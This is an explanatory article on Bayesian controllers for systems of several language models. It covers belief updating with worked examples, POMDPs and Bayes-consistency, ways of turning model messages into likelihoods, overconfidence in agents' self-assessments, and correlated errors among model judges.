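# Bayesian control of systems built from several language models

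## What the controller decides and what Bayes-consistent means

Bayesian control is a way of running a system built from several language models and tools. One component, the controller (also called the orchestrator or control layer), keeps a probability for each possible answer to the question the task depends on, and revises those probabilities whenever a model or tool returns a message. It makes another call only if the expected improvement in the final decision is worth more than the call costs. The mathematics is much older than language models, but its application to them is recent, and many working systems still rely on fixed rules or on a prompt that tells one language model to coordinate the rest.

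A coding system makes a convenient example. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, tested one in which a language model, the generator, writes a candidate program. Critics, meaning cheap and fallible checks, then inspect it. One critic runs the public tests that come with the task, and another is a small language model that reads the code and returns PASS or FAIL. (A third only checks syntax.) Last comes a verifier, an expensive run of the full hidden test suite, whose result the system treats as settling the matter. Add a human reviewer, whom the original system lacked, and the controller faces most of the choices that such systems present:

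- call a critic or the verifier on the current program;
- send the task to a generator, and if there are several, pick one, which is known as routing;
- stop and deliver the program;
- abstain, delivering nothing;
- escalate, handing the case to the human.

Each of these choices depends on whether the current program is correct, which the controller cannot observe. This is the hidden state. The controller's belief is its probability distribution over the hidden state at a given moment. Since the program is either correct or incorrect, the probability that it is correct is enough to specify the belief.

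### One update, worked through

Suppose that 70 per cent of the generator's first attempts at this kind of task are correct. The controller's prior, before any check has run, is then 0.7. In the coding study, the prior was the generator's measured pass rate on each benchmark, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.96. Suppose also that correct programs pass the public tests 90 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 10 per cent of the time. These two invented figures are likelihoods. An observation model is a rule that gives such likelihoods for every message a tool might return.

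The tests pass. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how well it predicted that message, and gives the posterior, the belief after the evidence:

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.955

The same calculation is easier in odds. The prior odds that the program is correct are 7 to 3. A correct program is nine times as likely to pass the tests as an incorrect one, so the likelihood ratio is nine. Multiplying the prior odds by nine gives 21 to 1. Had the tests failed, the belief that the program is correct would have dropped to about 0.206.

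To choose an action, the controller needs a utility for each outcome as well as a belief. Utility measures how good an outcome is, on the same scale as the costs of calls, and expected utility is its average over the hidden state, weighted by the belief. In the coding study, a verified correct program earned 100 units. With a slow verifier, one verification cost 90, a generation 10, the language-model critic 5 and the public tests 2, based mainly on waiting time. Verifying at belief *b* is therefore worth 100*b* − 90, which is positive only when *b* is above 0.9. On average, verifying would lose 20 units at the prior, gain about 5.5 after a pass and lose 69 after a failure. Stopping without verification is assumed to be worth 0, so the controller verifies after a pass and gives up after a failure. Generating another program would not help, because it costs 10 and even a program certain to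 be correct yields only 10 after verification. In the study's other set of costs, the verifier costs 5, so the break-even belief falls to 0.05 and it makes sense to verify nearly every program.

### The general frame

The sum above covers a single decision about a program that stays put. A real controller acts repeatedly, and some of its actions change the program. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. As Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it, a POMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a set of observations. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function gives the expected payoff, and an observation function gives the probability of each observation given the action and the state it led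 to. The agent never sees the state. It keeps a belief *b*, and after action *a* and observation *o* its new belief in state *s′* is

*b′*(*s′*) ∝ P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*), summing over *s*

The formula first updates the old belief to account for whatever the action may have done to the world, then reweights each resulting state by how well it predicts the observation. A critic call doesn't change the program, so the formula reduces to the update in the example. A generator call may change the state but returns no verdict. Papamarkou and colleagues handle it with two measured rates, the chance that a revision fixes a broken program and the chance that it breaks a working one. If those rates are 0.3 and 0.1, revising a program that has a 0.206 probability of working raises that probability to 0.206 × 0.9 + 0.794 × 0.3, or about 0.42.

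The controller keeps a whole distribution, rather than just the most probable state, because the best action can depend on how probable that state is. Programs with probabilities 0.55 and 0.95 of being correct are both "probably correct", but with the slow verifier only the second is worth verifying. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about a robot in a corridor, which should look for a landmark if it is lost and otherwise continue its errand. They also stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between acting and gathering information. For example, stopping to ask for directions delays the robot, and it can learn that a corridor is a dead end by driving into the wall.

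If the controller computes the belief properly, using correct transition and observation functions, the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the history of calls and messages would improve the estimate of the current state. The controller could then in principle discard the transcript, which matters when transcripts are long. However, nobody has correct transition and observation functions for free text. The coding controller also has to remember its remaining budget and which critics it has already used, because these affect what it can still do.

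### Bayes-consistent choice

Bayes-consistency is defined relative to a utility, a prior over the hidden state, and a model of how actions change that state and how messages arise from it. A controller is Bayes-consistent if, after every history of calls and messages that could occur, it takes an action with the highest expected utility. This expectation uses the belief that Bayes' rule gives from the prior and that history, and it accounts for the choices the controller will make later. The definition constrains only the controller's choices, so the controller need not store a probability.

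A fixed rule can act as if Bayesian without using any probabilities. Suppose the rule is to run the public tests once, call the verifier if they pass, and give up if they fail. With the example's likelihoods and prices, and without the second critic and the human, this rule makes exactly the Bayesian choices for any prior between about 0.61 and 0.96. On a harder class of task, with a prior of 0.3, it no longer does. A pass then raises the belief only to 0.79, below the 0.9 needed for verification, so the Bayesian choice is to give up at once. The fixed rule still runs the tests and calls the verifier after a pass, losing 5.6 units per task on average. Training can also produce as-if behaviour. Mikulik and others showed in 2020 that networks with memory, trained across many tasks that require quick adaptation, come to predict approximately as a Bayes-optimal agent would, with the network's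 internal state serving as an implicit belief.

The definition fixes the prior and the observation model first because almost any behaviour passes if an observer may pick them afterwards. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) cites a result by Shmaya and Yariv that beliefs are compatible with Bayes' rule as long as the prior lies inside the range that the posteriors span. For a two-state belief, that means only that some messages raise it and some lower it. Noor and Yang want a stricter standard, under which the agent's private model must have a plausible explanation, and they study distrust as that explanation. Their agent gives weight τ to a source's stated error rates and the remaining weight to an alternative account of where the message came from. If τ is 0.8 in the example and the alternative is that the test result is a coin flip, a pass has likelihoods of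 0.82 and 0.18, and the belief rises to 0.914 instead of the 0.955 it would reach under full trust. An observer who takes the stated rates at face value would conclude that this controller under-reacts, even though it follows Bayes' rule under its own model.

A controller can be Bayes-consistent relative to its own model and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often the events occur. Suppose incorrect programs pass the public tests 30 per cent of the time, but the controller's model puts the rate at 10 per cent. After a pass, the controller assigns a probability of 0.955 that the program is correct, but only 0.63 / 0.72, or 87.5 per cent, of the programs that pass are correct. Each verification then loses 2.5 units on average, even though every choice is still Bayes-consistent relative to the controller's model. A controller can also be calibrated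 but useless for deciding which programs to verify, as when 70 per cent of programs are correct and it assigns 0.7 to every one, whatever the test results.

A Bayesian controller also differs from a Bayesian language model, which would keep a probability distribution over its own weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, and predict each next word by averaging over that distribution. This has so far required too much computation to be practical. It would also measure uncertainty about the next word, which is different from uncertainty about the task. A model can assign a probability near one to the next token in a program that will fail its tests, or split its probability between two phrasings of a correct answer.

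### Why a belief should not drift

Before the public tests run, the controller in the example assigns probability 0.66 to a pass and 0.34 to a failure. A pass would raise its belief to 0.955, and a failure would lower it to 0.206. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.70, which is the controller's current belief. The same is true for any observation and any prior, because multiplying each posterior by the probability of the message that produces it and summing over messages gives the prior. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

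Anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. The direction of the next update has to be unpredictable, but its size need not be. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the next update will probably be small once most of the evidence is in. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes the same property in medicine, where a patient's estimated risk has no systematic tendency to keep moving in the same direction after a test result. The paper notes that this is an idealisation, because real risk estimates are not exact conditional expectations.

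The controller computes the average in the martingale property with its own observation model, which makes the property useful as a check. In the earlier example, the critic passes 30 per cent of bad programs but the controller assumes 10 per cent. Programs then pass 72 per cent of the time, and the average belief rises from 0.70 before the test to 0.745 after it. An engineer could spot that drift in the logs without knowing which programs were correct. The absence of drift is weaker evidence, since a controller that never updates its beliefs doesn't drift either.

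Researchers have applied the same check to language models. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model rate how strongly a language model held a view at the start and end of its reasoning, then regressed the change on the starting rating. For a Bayesian, the slope is zero. They found widespread positive slopes on forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers, meaning that models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Where the truth was known, steeper slopes were associated with lower accuracy. Akke and colleagues found the opposite when five frontier models chose batches of experiments on seven biochemical and materials datasets, with all five overreacting to incoming results. The two findings may be compatible, because entrenchment had previously appeared where models had rich prior knowledge and little new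 data, whereas Akke and colleagues kept supplying new measurements.

Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the check. Overestimating the starting belief makes the following change look too low, and underestimating it makes the change look too high, so measurement error makes even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact. The overreaction remained after they corrected for this. A controller that stores its belief as a number avoids the problem because its belief doesn't have to be estimated.

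### Older roots, and the thesis

During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis worked on the problem of when to stop sampling. Abraham Wald solved it with a test that examines observations one at a time, and published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). The test tracks the accumulated likelihood ratio between two hypotheses and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower threshold. It is an early example of acting as if Bayesian. The test uses no prior, but in 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz showed that every such test is also the Bayesian solution for some choice of losses for wrong decisions and for each observation. They used this result to prove that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

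QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, an economics lecture with code, works through an example of choosing between two hypotheses, with a loss of 25 for a wrong decision and 1.25 for each observation. The best policy is to keep sampling while the probability of one hypothesis is between 0.256 and 0.794. In 500 simulated runs with the other hypothesis true, the policy stopped after 2.82 observations on average and chose correctly 80 per cent of the time. Doubling the loss per observation made it stop sooner and err more often.

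Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966 gives a way to calculate how much a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. Karl Johan Åström described the POMDP framework in 1965, operations researchers developed it, and Kaelbling and colleagues applied it to planning in artificial intelligence. The coding controller descends fairly directly from all of this work.

*Position: Agentic AI systems should be making Bayes-consistent decisions* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, May 2026; listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning for 2026), hereafter *Position*, makes the general case for such controllers. It argues that the controller should make Bayes-consistent decisions but that the language models under it need not be Bayesian. The controller treats the models as black boxes and their messages as noisy evidence, much as a navigation system treats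 its sensor readings. It holds a belief over a few quantities that matter to the decision, such as whether the code will pass or which of three faults caused an outage, and uses expected utility to choose whether to make another call, stop or escalate. *Position* presents its examples as design patterns, not finished systems, and grants that simple prompting works well on short, low-stakes tasks. It also acknowledges that the controller's posterior is only as sound as the observation models behind it, and no one has a ready-made likelihood for a paragraph of free text from a language model.

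## Turning a model's message into evidence

To assign a likelihood to free text, an engineer first has to decide what the text is evidence about. In the coding example, the hidden state is whether the program would pass the full test suite. In *Position*, Papamarkou and colleagues also describe a production outage in which the hidden state is one of three causes: a memory leak, a race condition (a fault that depends on which of several simultaneous operations finishes first), or a change in an outside service's interface. The controller keeps a probability for each cause. One agent inspects the logs, another reviews recent code changes, and each message shifts the three probabilities.

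Both states suit a controller because the best action depends on them and because someone eventually learns the truth, which supplies labelled cases to learn from. The outage list has a weakness that pass-or-fail lacks. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed causes, so if an unlisted cause such as a full disk brought the system down, the controller may still assign high probability to whichever listed cause fits the logs best, even if the fit is poor. An "other" entry helps, but someone then has to estimate what the logs look like when the cause is one that nobody thought of.

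*Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making* (Amin, 2026) describes a controller for screening job applicants, but its states are less well chosen. The four states are clear reject, phone-screen candidate, interview candidate and strong hire. Three of these are named after what the recruiter should do next, and their definitions list things a résumé would show, such as a relevant degree or less than a year of experience. So a controller that reads the résumé is partly matching it against a definition. The cost of a bad decision depends on whether the person would do the job well, which is harder to establish.

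When an agent works through many steps, the state could describe the current step or the whole attempt. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, prefers the whole attempt, because several different actions may be reasonable at any one step, whereas the task ends either solved or unsolved. The choice matters because well-calibrated probabilities for the steps don't guarantee a well-calibrated probability for the attempt, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose each of two steps goes right 90 per cent of the time. Both go right 81 per cent of the time if the errors are independent, 90 per cent if they always occur in the same attempts, and 80 per cent if they never do. With ten such steps, the probability that all go right is 35 per cent if the errors are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to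 90 per cent if they are not. A controller whose decisions depend on whether the task will succeed should therefore estimate that probability directly.

### Why next-word probabilities are not the belief

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the model would write exactly this text, so it shouldn't be used as the belief that the text is correct. A 200-token program in which every token had probability 0.99 gets about 0.13, whatever its chance of working, and an equally good program twice as long would get about 0.02. The literature distinguishes syntactic uncertainty, which is about wording, from semantic uncertainty, which is about meaning.

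Token probabilities can still carry information about the outcome. In the coding study, Papamarkou and colleagues compared several ways of rating a program's trustworthiness. For each, they discarded the lowest-rated programs and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. On medium and hard problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the probability of the whole program scored 0.80 on average, while perplexity, which adjusts for length, scored only 0.37. A Bayesian belief built from the critics' and verifier's earlier reports scored 0.87. The share of checks that had succeeded scored about 0.80, and it beat the belief on the medium problems.

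Retraining a model can also change how its token probabilities relate to success. Hathidara studied Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in two text-based games and a simulated web shop. Before extra training, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities predicted success better than the confidence it stated in words. After training, the spread had shrunk about sixfold, and in two of the three environments it was smallest on the steps of failing attempts. An engineer can feed token probabilities to the controller as one more message, but has to learn from outcomes what they indicate, and learn it again when the model changes.

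### Counting past cases

When a tool returns one of a few fixed messages, a table of counts can serve as the observation model. For each task in the coding study, Papamarkou and colleagues drew three programs from the generator, ran every critic on them, and then ran the verifier to see which were correct. They estimated the controller's numbers on three quarters of the data and kept the rest for testing. If a critic passed *k* of the *n* correct programs, they set the probability that it passes a correct program to (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), and did the same for incorrect programs.

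Suppose the public tests pass 54 of 60 correct programs and 4 of 40 incorrect ones. Smoothing adds one to each number of passes and two to each total, which gives rates of 55/62, or 0.89, and 5/42, or 0.12. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 7.5, compared with nine from the raw rates. Smoothing matters most in small samples. If none of 12 incorrect programs had passed, the raw rate would be zero, so a single pass would raise the probability that a program is correct to 1, and no later evidence could lower it. The smoothed rate would be 1/14, or 7 per cent. In Bayesian terms, the smoothed rate is the average rate after seeing the counts, if every rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand.

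When a generator is usually right, it produces few incorrect programs from which to estimate how often such programs pass. On HumanEvalFix, a set of 164 bug-fixing tasks, one generator was right 96 per cent of the time, which leaves roughly 14 incorrect programs among the 369 in the calibration data. With so few, a true pass rate of 20 per cent could easily be estimated as 7 or 36 per cent, and the controller then treats the estimate as exact.

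Rates measured in one setting also may not hold in another. The study's language-model critic, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed correct bug fixes by Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often than incorrect ones, by 96 percentage points. On the same generator's solutions to medium LiveCodeBench problems, it passed *incorrect* programs more often, by 10 points. A controller that applied the bug-fixing rates to the LiveCodeBench solutions would treat a nearly uninformative verdict as almost conclusive. The study avoids this by keeping separate rates for each pairing of benchmark and generator, which multiplies the labelled data it needs.

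A similar problem arises within a single task, because the controller also applies rates measured on first drafts to later drafts. If the generator revises a program after seeing which public test failed, the new version will probably pass that test whether or not it is correct. A pass on the second draft is then weaker evidence of correctness than the table implies.

Messages are easy to count only when they come from a short list, and free-form prose doesn't. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, get such a list by using the language model as a sensor. To judge whether a customer-service conversation resolved the problem, an engineer has the model answer a few set questions, such as whether the customer understood the proposed solution. With four yes-or-no questions, each transcript produces one of 16 patterns of answers. The engineer can then run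 the model on synthetic or public texts whose state is known and count how often each pattern appears in each state.

But the table grows quickly, and whatever the questions don't cover is lost. In another example, Jain and Krishnamurthy ask 16 yes-or-no questions about each financial news article, which makes 65,536 possible patterns of answers. Nobody has enough labelled articles to fill the table, so the engineer must either treat the answers as independent once the state is known or fit a model.

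### Fitting a predictor and dividing by the base rate

*Position* suggests fitting a model, but of the outcome instead of the text. On past tasks, the engineer trains a predictor *q*(*y* | *z*), which gives the probability of outcome *y* after message *z*. The input might be features of the text, or a confidence that the language model states. The controller then divides the prediction by the base rate *p*₀(*y*), the frequency of that outcome before anyone looks at a message. Bayes' rule explains why this works:

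P(*z* | *y*) = P(*z*) × P(*y* | *z*) / *p*₀(*y*)

The left side is the likelihood the controller needs. The factor P(*z*), the overall probability of receiving that exact message, is the same for every outcome, so it cancels when the controller rescales its probabilities to add up to one. The controller therefore doesn't have to estimate P(*z*), which would be impractical for a paragraph of text.

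The program in the first section had a prior of 0.7, and the controller's belief that it was correct fell to 0.206 after it failed the public tests. A reviewing model now writes a favourable paragraph about it, and the fitted predictor gives a program with such a review a 0.9 probability of being correct. Dividing by the base rates gives 0.9/0.7 for correct and 0.1/0.3 for incorrect, and the ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio, 27/7, or about 3.9. The odds after the failed tests were 7 to 27, so the new odds are even and the belief is 0.5. If the controller had skipped the division and multiplied by the predictor's odds of 9 to 1, it would have counted the base rate twice and reached 0.7.

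The divisor has to be the base rate in the predictor's training data. *Position* uses the controller's prior, which is right only when it matches that base rate, and the two often differ. Engineers commonly train on a balanced set, with as many failures as successes. An output of 0.9 from such a predictor means a likelihood ratio of nine, and dividing by 0.7 and 0.3 would cut that ratio by more than half.

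*Position* raises the objection that this only moves the difficulty from judging uncertainty to building a predictor that judges it. It answers that the predictor is an ordinary statistical component, which an engineer can fit to logged outcomes, check on held-out tasks and refit when conditions drift. This seems right where outcomes arrive regularly, as with tests, but it helps much less with a policy question that nobody will settle. *Position* doesn't assume that the predictor extracts everything relevant from the text, and proposes testing whether richer features would change the predictions or the decisions.

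### Asking how typical the evidence is

Amin's method needs no labelled messages. The controller prompts a language model to assume that the applicant belongs to a given state, such as "strong hire", and to rate how typical the résumé is of such a person, from 0 to 10. It repeats this for each of the four states with each of five different models. It then divides every score by ten, takes the median across models for each state, and uses these medians as likelihoods.

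Suppose the medians for one résumé are 0.2 for clear reject, 0.5 for phone screen, 0.8 for interview and 0.6 for strong hire. Amin's priors for those states are 65, 25, 8 and 2 per cent. Multiplying each median by its prior and rescaling gives 39, 38, 19 and 4 per cent. The résumé fits "interview" best, but such applicants are rare enough that "clear reject" is still slightly more probable than "phone screen" and well above "interview".

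The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are typicality scores, not likelihoods. For each state, the likelihoods of all possible messages must add up to one, while typicality scores have no such limit. Almost every résumé can look somewhat typical of a loosely described state like "borderline", and each high score for that state takes probability from the others. If the scores were likelihoods, a state compatible with many different résumés would have to give each of them a lower score.

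Typicality and frequency can even move in opposite directions. Adding a degree from a famous university to a résumé makes it more typical of a strong hire. It also makes that exact résumé less common, among strong hires as much as anyone else. The controller needs a likelihood ratio, and a model that considers one state at a time never compares two. (Amin calls the prompts contrastive, but each one mentions a single state.)

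The scale is also a problem. Scores from 1 to 10 can't express a likelihood ratio above ten, but the public tests on one generator's easy LiveCodeBench programs had a ratio of at least 75, judging by the pass rates in the coding study. A median score of zero rules a state out permanently. Raising a score from 1 to 2 doubles the odds, while raising it from 9 to 10 increases them by a ninth, and there is no reason to think a language model chooses its scores to match those ratios.

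Amin argues that dividing by ten is enough because Bayes' rule needs likelihoods only up to a constant. This works only if the scores are proportional to the likelihoods, with the same constant for every state. Amin also proves that the median's error is never larger than the median of the individual models' errors. But the proof measures error against the true likelihood, and the true probability of any particular 500-word résumé is nearly zero in every state. By that measure a score of 0.28 is wrong by almost 0.28, and the theorem does not show that the ratios between the states' scores are accurate.

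The scores can still be useful, because a controller can learn what they mean as it would with any other message, by counting how often each score occurs in each state or by fitting a predictor to them. But that requires the labelled cases that the method was supposed to avoid. Amin's experiment, discussed in a later section, reports savings from the whole controller, so it gives little evidence about whether the scores behave as likelihoods.

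### What a classifier can and cannot do

Amin justifies asking about typicality with several impossibility theorems about classifiers, which are models that report the probability of each state given the evidence. The theorems are supposed to show that a controller can't be built on such reports, however accurate they are.

Amin's boldest theorem is that nobody can correct a classifier's output for a new base rate. In the paper's example, a language model gives a borderline job applicant a 0.60 probability of being qualified. Online discussions of hiring may have left the model assuming that half of all applicants are qualified, when the real figure is 5 to 10 per cent. Amin concedes in the proof that someone who knew the old base rate could recover the likelihood ratios, but calls them "insufficient" for working out a new posterior.

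Bayes' rule needs only ratios, as Amin assumes in defending division by ten. A probability of 0.60 is odds of 1.5, and under a 50 per cent base rate the prior odds are 1, so the résumé has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. With a base rate of 10 per cent, the prior odds are 1/9, so the new odds are 1.5/9, or about 0.167, and the corrected probability is 0.14. Amin's example gives 0.15 as the right answer for this applicant. With more than two states, the controller multiplies each reported probability by the new base rate over the old one, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

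The correction depends on the old base rate, which nobody knows for a language model. The 50 per cent is Amin's guess. If the model's implicit base rate were 30 per cent, the same report of 0.60 would correspond to 0.28 in the real applicant pool, and if it were 70 per cent, to 0.07. The model may not have a consistent implicit base rate. The correction also requires that qualified applicants' résumés look the same in both populations, and that unqualified applicants' résumés do too. So in practice, as Amin warns, a controller shouldn't take a language model's stated probability at face value in a setting with different base rates. The remedy is to use outcomes in the new setting to estimate how stated probabilities relate to actual ones.

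Amin objects that this requires outcomes for people whom the controller would have rejected, and a company would have to interview some applicants at random to get them. This is a real drawback of any method that learns from outcomes, and typicality scores avoid it only because nobody checks them against outcomes.

Another theorem shows that, if the base rate is unavailable, a classifier's belief after one piece of evidence can be updated for a second only by querying the model again on both together. This is a minor defect, since Amin's controller also has to query its models again when new evidence arrives. Amin also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the state is known. Under that assumption, anyone who knows the classifier's base rate can query it on the second piece alone, divide the result by the base rate, and multiply the earlier belief by that ratio, as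 in the fitted-predictor method. When the assumption fails, querying the classifier on all the evidence at once is safer, because it can then allow for overlap between the two pieces.

The third theorem, about deciding whether to gather evidence, holds up best. Suppose a controller's belief is 0.7 and a check costs 2 units. The public test suite, with its likelihood ratio of nine, may well be worth running at that cost, but a coin flip is worth nothing. The belief and the cost are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to decide whether to run the check. The controller also needs a forecast of what result the check would give in each state. A table of counts supplies this directly, which is how the controller in the first section could expect a pass with probability 0.66 before running the tests. A fitted predictor can also supply it if the engineer keeps an archive of past messages,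 since the archive shows how often the predictor gives each value.

Typicality scores can't forecast what a phone interview will reveal, because a model can't rate how typical an interview is until it has taken place. To decide whether to hold one, Amin's controller uses a probability of 0.7 that the interview will reveal the applicant's true state and 0.3 that it will reveal nothing. Amin bases the 0.7 on a correlation of 0.68 between past interviews and later success. This observation model is crude but usable, and a controller built on a classifier could use it equally well.

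### How overconfident models are about their own work

The easiest message to obtain is the model's own estimate of whether it has succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software projects. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct. The reviewer could search the code but not run it.

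| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates, after grouping similar estimates. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. All three models estimated their success rates at roughly two to three times the true figures, and no model's estimates reliably separated its successes from its failures. Estimates made before the work began separated them slightly better, although with 100 tasks the differences could be luck. Asking partway through didn't help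 much either. Claude's confidence fell during 97 per cent of its attempts, about as far on the successes as on the failures.

Recalibration can remove most of the overconfidence. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters that maps stated probabilities to observed success rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The 0.01 figure is based on 100 tasks, and the error would probably be higher on new ones, but a few hundred labelled outcomes should be plenty to fit two parameters.

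Recalibration keeps the reviewer's estimates from overstating how much it knows, but the curve can't change their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimates for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. An estimate one standard deviation above the average for failures would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, and would raise the controller's probability of success from the base rate of 0.35 to 0.41. For Claude and Gemini, the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates more on failures than on successes, so it may have helped separate the two, which recalibration can't do. Neither difference was statistically significant.

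Newer models have since replaced these three, but later work on other agents still finds that stated confidence is a weak predictor of success unless it is trained. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the number of steps taken. They also found overconfidence late in long attempts, which was hidden when they averaged over all stages. A recalibration curve fitted to the pooled data would miss it too, so a controller that consults the agent repeatedly may need separate curves for early and late steps, each with its own labelled cases.

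Hathidara tried to improve the confidence itself through training. At each step the model states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and when the attempt ends it receives a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is highest when *c* equals *p*, so exaggerating lowers it. In one of the text games, training on live attempts reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. The training used 120 rounds of 24 attempts, nearly 2,900 in all, each with a known outcome.

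A less demanding version used recorded attempts, with about 1,000 labelled steps from 200 to 372 games in each environment. AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this gain reflected how far along the attempt was, since a predictor given only the step number and the length of the output did as well as the trained confidence or better in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence was close to chance.

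The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It could often recognise them from the first step, but it was much worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Knowing which tasks are hard improves the controller's prior and helps it decide whether to start a task or hand it to a human, but it helps little in choosing between two programs written for the same task. If the controller bases its prior on the task's difficulty and then treats the agent's low confidence as new evidence about the program, it counts the difficulty twice.

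## Combining evidence from models that make the same mistakes

The simplest way to combine messages from several models is to multiply their likelihood ratios. This is correct only if the messages are conditionally independent, meaning that once the hidden state is known, one message doesn't help to predict another. For messages *z*₁ and *z*₂ and state *y*,

P(*z*₁, *z*₂ | *y*) = P(*z*₁ | *y*) × P(*z*₂ | *y*)

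Conditionally independent messages can still agree often. Two good critics will both pass most correct programs because the programs are correct. But conditional independence requires that, among incorrect programs, the second critic is no more likely to pass those the first passed than those the first rejected.

Language models are likely to break this condition for several reasons. Developers train them on overlapping text, so two models may have learned the same misconception about a library function. An ambiguous phrase in a shared prompt can mislead both. If both read the same outdated documentation, both may approve a call to a function that no longer exists. Some bugs are also hard for anyone to spot, so even models with nothing in common would tend to miss the same ones.

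Suppose a controller starts with a 50 per cent belief that a program is correct, then receives five favourable messages, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the messages are independent, the combined ratio is 4⁵, or 1,024, and the belief rises to 99.9 per cent. If the last four are copies of the first, they add no evidence, and the belief should be 80 per cent. The slow verifier from the first section is worth calling only when the belief is above 90 per cent. A controller that treats the copies as independent calculates an expected gain of 9.9 units from calling it, but the call loses 10 units on average.

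Tempering means raising each likelihood to a power, usually below one. An exponent of 1/5 turns each likelihood ratio of 4 into about 1.32, and the product of five such ratios is 4, which brings the probability back to 80 per cent. But if the messages are actually independent, the tempered controller still reaches only 80 per cent and abandons programs that are almost certainly correct.

The accuracy of each model can't settle which case applies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

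*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models wrongly accept 10 and 5 per cent of false claims, and each accepts 95 per cent of true ones. Both will accept the same false claim 0.5 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 5 per cent of the time if the weaker model makes every error that the better one makes. Joint acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of about 180 if the models are independent, but only 19, the same as the better model alone, if their verdicts overlap as much as possible. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires comparing the two models' answers to the same questions.

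### How often models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

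Those percentages describe which wrong answer a model gives when it errs. A controller also needs an estimate of how reliable agreement between models is. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. Unanimity therefore gave odds of 10 to 1 that the answer was right, instead of about 5,000 to 1. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with a slim human majority isn't clearly wrong, but the models' errors remained strongly correlated on pairs where at least 80 per cent of the annotators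 agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step somewhat increased the correlation.

A common summary is the effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

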